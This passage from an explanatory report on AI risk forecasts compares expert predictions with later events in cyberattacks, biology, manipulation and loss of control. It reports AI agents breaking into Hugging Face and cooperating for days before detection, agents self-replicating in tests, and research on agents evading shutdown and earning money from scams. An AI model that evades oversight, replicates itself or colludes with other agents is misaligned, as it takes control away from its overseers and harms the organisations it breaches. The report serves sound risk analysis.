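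|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI, which is good at finding flaws and writing malicious code | Whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall, and whether attackers or defenders will gain more | Whether security measures can stop people from secretly tampering with AI systems |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI gives detailed, relevant information and equals or beats experts on many tests | How much this adds to the real risk, given the difficulty of getting materials and doing the work | Whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise |
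| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-made content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content | How strong the effect is in realistic conditions | Whether teaching people about AI protects them |
| Loss of control | AI shows early signs of the relevant abilities, mostly in laboratory tests | Whether these abilities and tendencies will grow into a serious risk | Whether such scenarios are plausible at all, and whether they could end in human extinction |

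All of these judgements rest on evidence from before December 2025, and some are now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. About four months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack. They also wrote that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. That is still roughly true, because Google's evidence on exploit_agent covers finding and exploiting flaws but not the rest of an intrusion.

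On manipulation, "as effectively" now understates AI's ability in text conversations, because AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters. On biology, Bengio and colleagues were still waiting for the results of a trial funded by the AI industry. The laboratory trial with novices has since found that AI helped them less than most forecasters expected.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and because models that undermined oversight usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together for days before OpenAI suspected them, which weakens these reasons. The conclusion may still hold, since the break-in did not meet their strict definition of loss of control.

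### Attacks that criminals automate

On 16 November 2026, Google forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks would emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the forecast has two stages. By about mid-February 2027, simple attacks would need little or no human help, and by about mid-May, more complex attacks by several agents would carry out almost all of a break-in.

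InternetUA adds that Google's forecast concerns the automation of work criminals now do themselves, not AI with its own intentions. A person would still want the attack, set up the system and start it. If the forecast is right, it supports the claim that AI lets attackers do more, but it is not evidence about whether AI will attack without an order.

Google has some basis for expecting this soon. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes two more systems that attackers already use. CAIRN appeared in break-ins at organisations including some in the American aerospace industry, and attackers used a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Anthropic also predicts that attacks will become far more autonomous because of scaffolding, the software that people build around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack.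 It expects scaffolding to become a better sign of a dangerous user than the techniques the user asks about.

The forecast will be hard to score unless people agree on what "fully autonomous" means. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* describes exploit_agent as the first fully autonomous attack, and by that definition part of the forecast had come true before Google made it. A stricter test would require a system to break into a network, explore it and steal something with no human instruction after the attack began. Investigators would also have to notice the attack and recover enough records to show that nobody intervened. That may get harder, because Google expects AI-run attacks to become stealthier.

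### Systems that keep themselves running

An AI system that could keep itself running despite attempts to shut it down would be a different kind of threat, because it could continue after everyone who started it wanted it to stop. METR (2024) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities this would take: getting and managing resources, evading shutdown and adapting to new challenges. According to PulseAugur's summary of a METR analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR found that such agents could earn money from scams and that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of them. METR nevertheless gave less priority to a separate threshold for this threat and concentrated on testing general autonomy.

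Some of the abilities are improving fast. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade Research raised the success rate of self-replication in its tests from 6% to 81% in a year by using newer models. Palisade also built a simulator in which one system makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours. This requires the number of copies to double about every 53 minutes without the system running out of suitable computers. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Its test computers were weakly defended, and it told the agents which ones to attack.

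The break-in at Hugging Face changed some researchers' expectations. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, compared it with incidents from six months earlier and wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes her as adding that this would happen through a takeover of the AI company itself. Her figure describes how far events have gone towards a takeover, not how likely one is or when it might happen.

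A more definite prediction is available only second-hand. In the discussion under *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a commenter interprets Cotra's later clarification to mean that agents will probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months. METR had already judged in May that agents could plausibly do this on a small scale, so the prediction adds something only if she means a deployment that would be hard to shut down. The discussion also contains doubts about a takeover in that time, because most of the possible routes, such as superhuman persuasion, a sudden robot coup and the release of a biological agent, seem unlikely to be available so soon.

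Other warnings are even less definite. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that "even more powerful agents" would come soon and that the world does not know how to build them safely (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*). The outside investigators think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is compatible with almost any probability, so what happens by then will not show whether these people were right.

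Bengio and colleagues report that some sceptics think AI will never develop the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The events of July partly support the second group, because most of the agents stopped when their runs ended and staff removed the rest. But they also expose a weakness in that group's argument, because OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert in June and the staff who investigated it let the run continue.

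### How earlier forecasts turned out

Enough forecasts can now be checked to show some of the errors that experts make. The comparison should also include the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, which predicted that AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons by late 2025, and Google Cloud's prediction that attackers' use of AI would go from the exception to the norm in 2026.

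| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not match top virologists on a written test until after 2030 (most participants in the 2025 study) | It did so by April 2025 | Too slow, by more than five years |
| The length of hacking task that AI can do doubles every eight months (UK AI Security Institute, November 2025) | The institute revised this to 4.7 months, and the next models beat that too | Too slow |
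| No model released in 2026 will solve the Zero Energy network (UK AI Security Institute) | Two models solved it | Too slow |
| 27% of novices with AI will complete three laboratory tasks (median of 77 forecasters) | 5.2% did | Too high |
| AI will support novices with biological weapons by late 2025 (forum post) | AI helped novices on written tests, but the laboratory trial found no significant benefit | Probably too fast |
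| AI will become the norm for attackers in 2026 (Google Cloud) | Many groups adopted it, but nobody knows in what share of attacks | Right direction, but hard to check |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do in tests and overestimated what inexperienced people can do with them. The 0.3% forecast of an epidemic depends on both, so the errors may partly cancel out, and it is unclear whether the forecast is too high or too low.

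Forecasters who knew the subject also made the second error. The 17 virologists expected 40% of the novices with AI to complete the laboratory tasks, while the superforecasters expected 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how long it took them to learn techniques they now use every day, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. The forecasters now expect that if the trial were repeated, 7% of novices would complete the tasks with the models of 2026 and 11% with those of 2030.

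Longer-range predictions have a mixed record. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make tailored phishing cheap within about five years. The phishing experiments of 2023 and 2024 largely confirmed this, using models that did not exist when the forecast was made.

People who have long warned about misaligned AI also say their predictions came true. The blogger thezvi (2026) calls the break-in "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Such writers had described AI systems escaping, cooperating and deceiving in advance. But a prediction without a date can't be proved wrong, and people easily remember the predictions that fit. One of the best-known predictions, that AI systems will try to keep themselves running, fits less well. CBS News reports that agents pressed one another to accept what they called "permadeath"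 for the good of the group.
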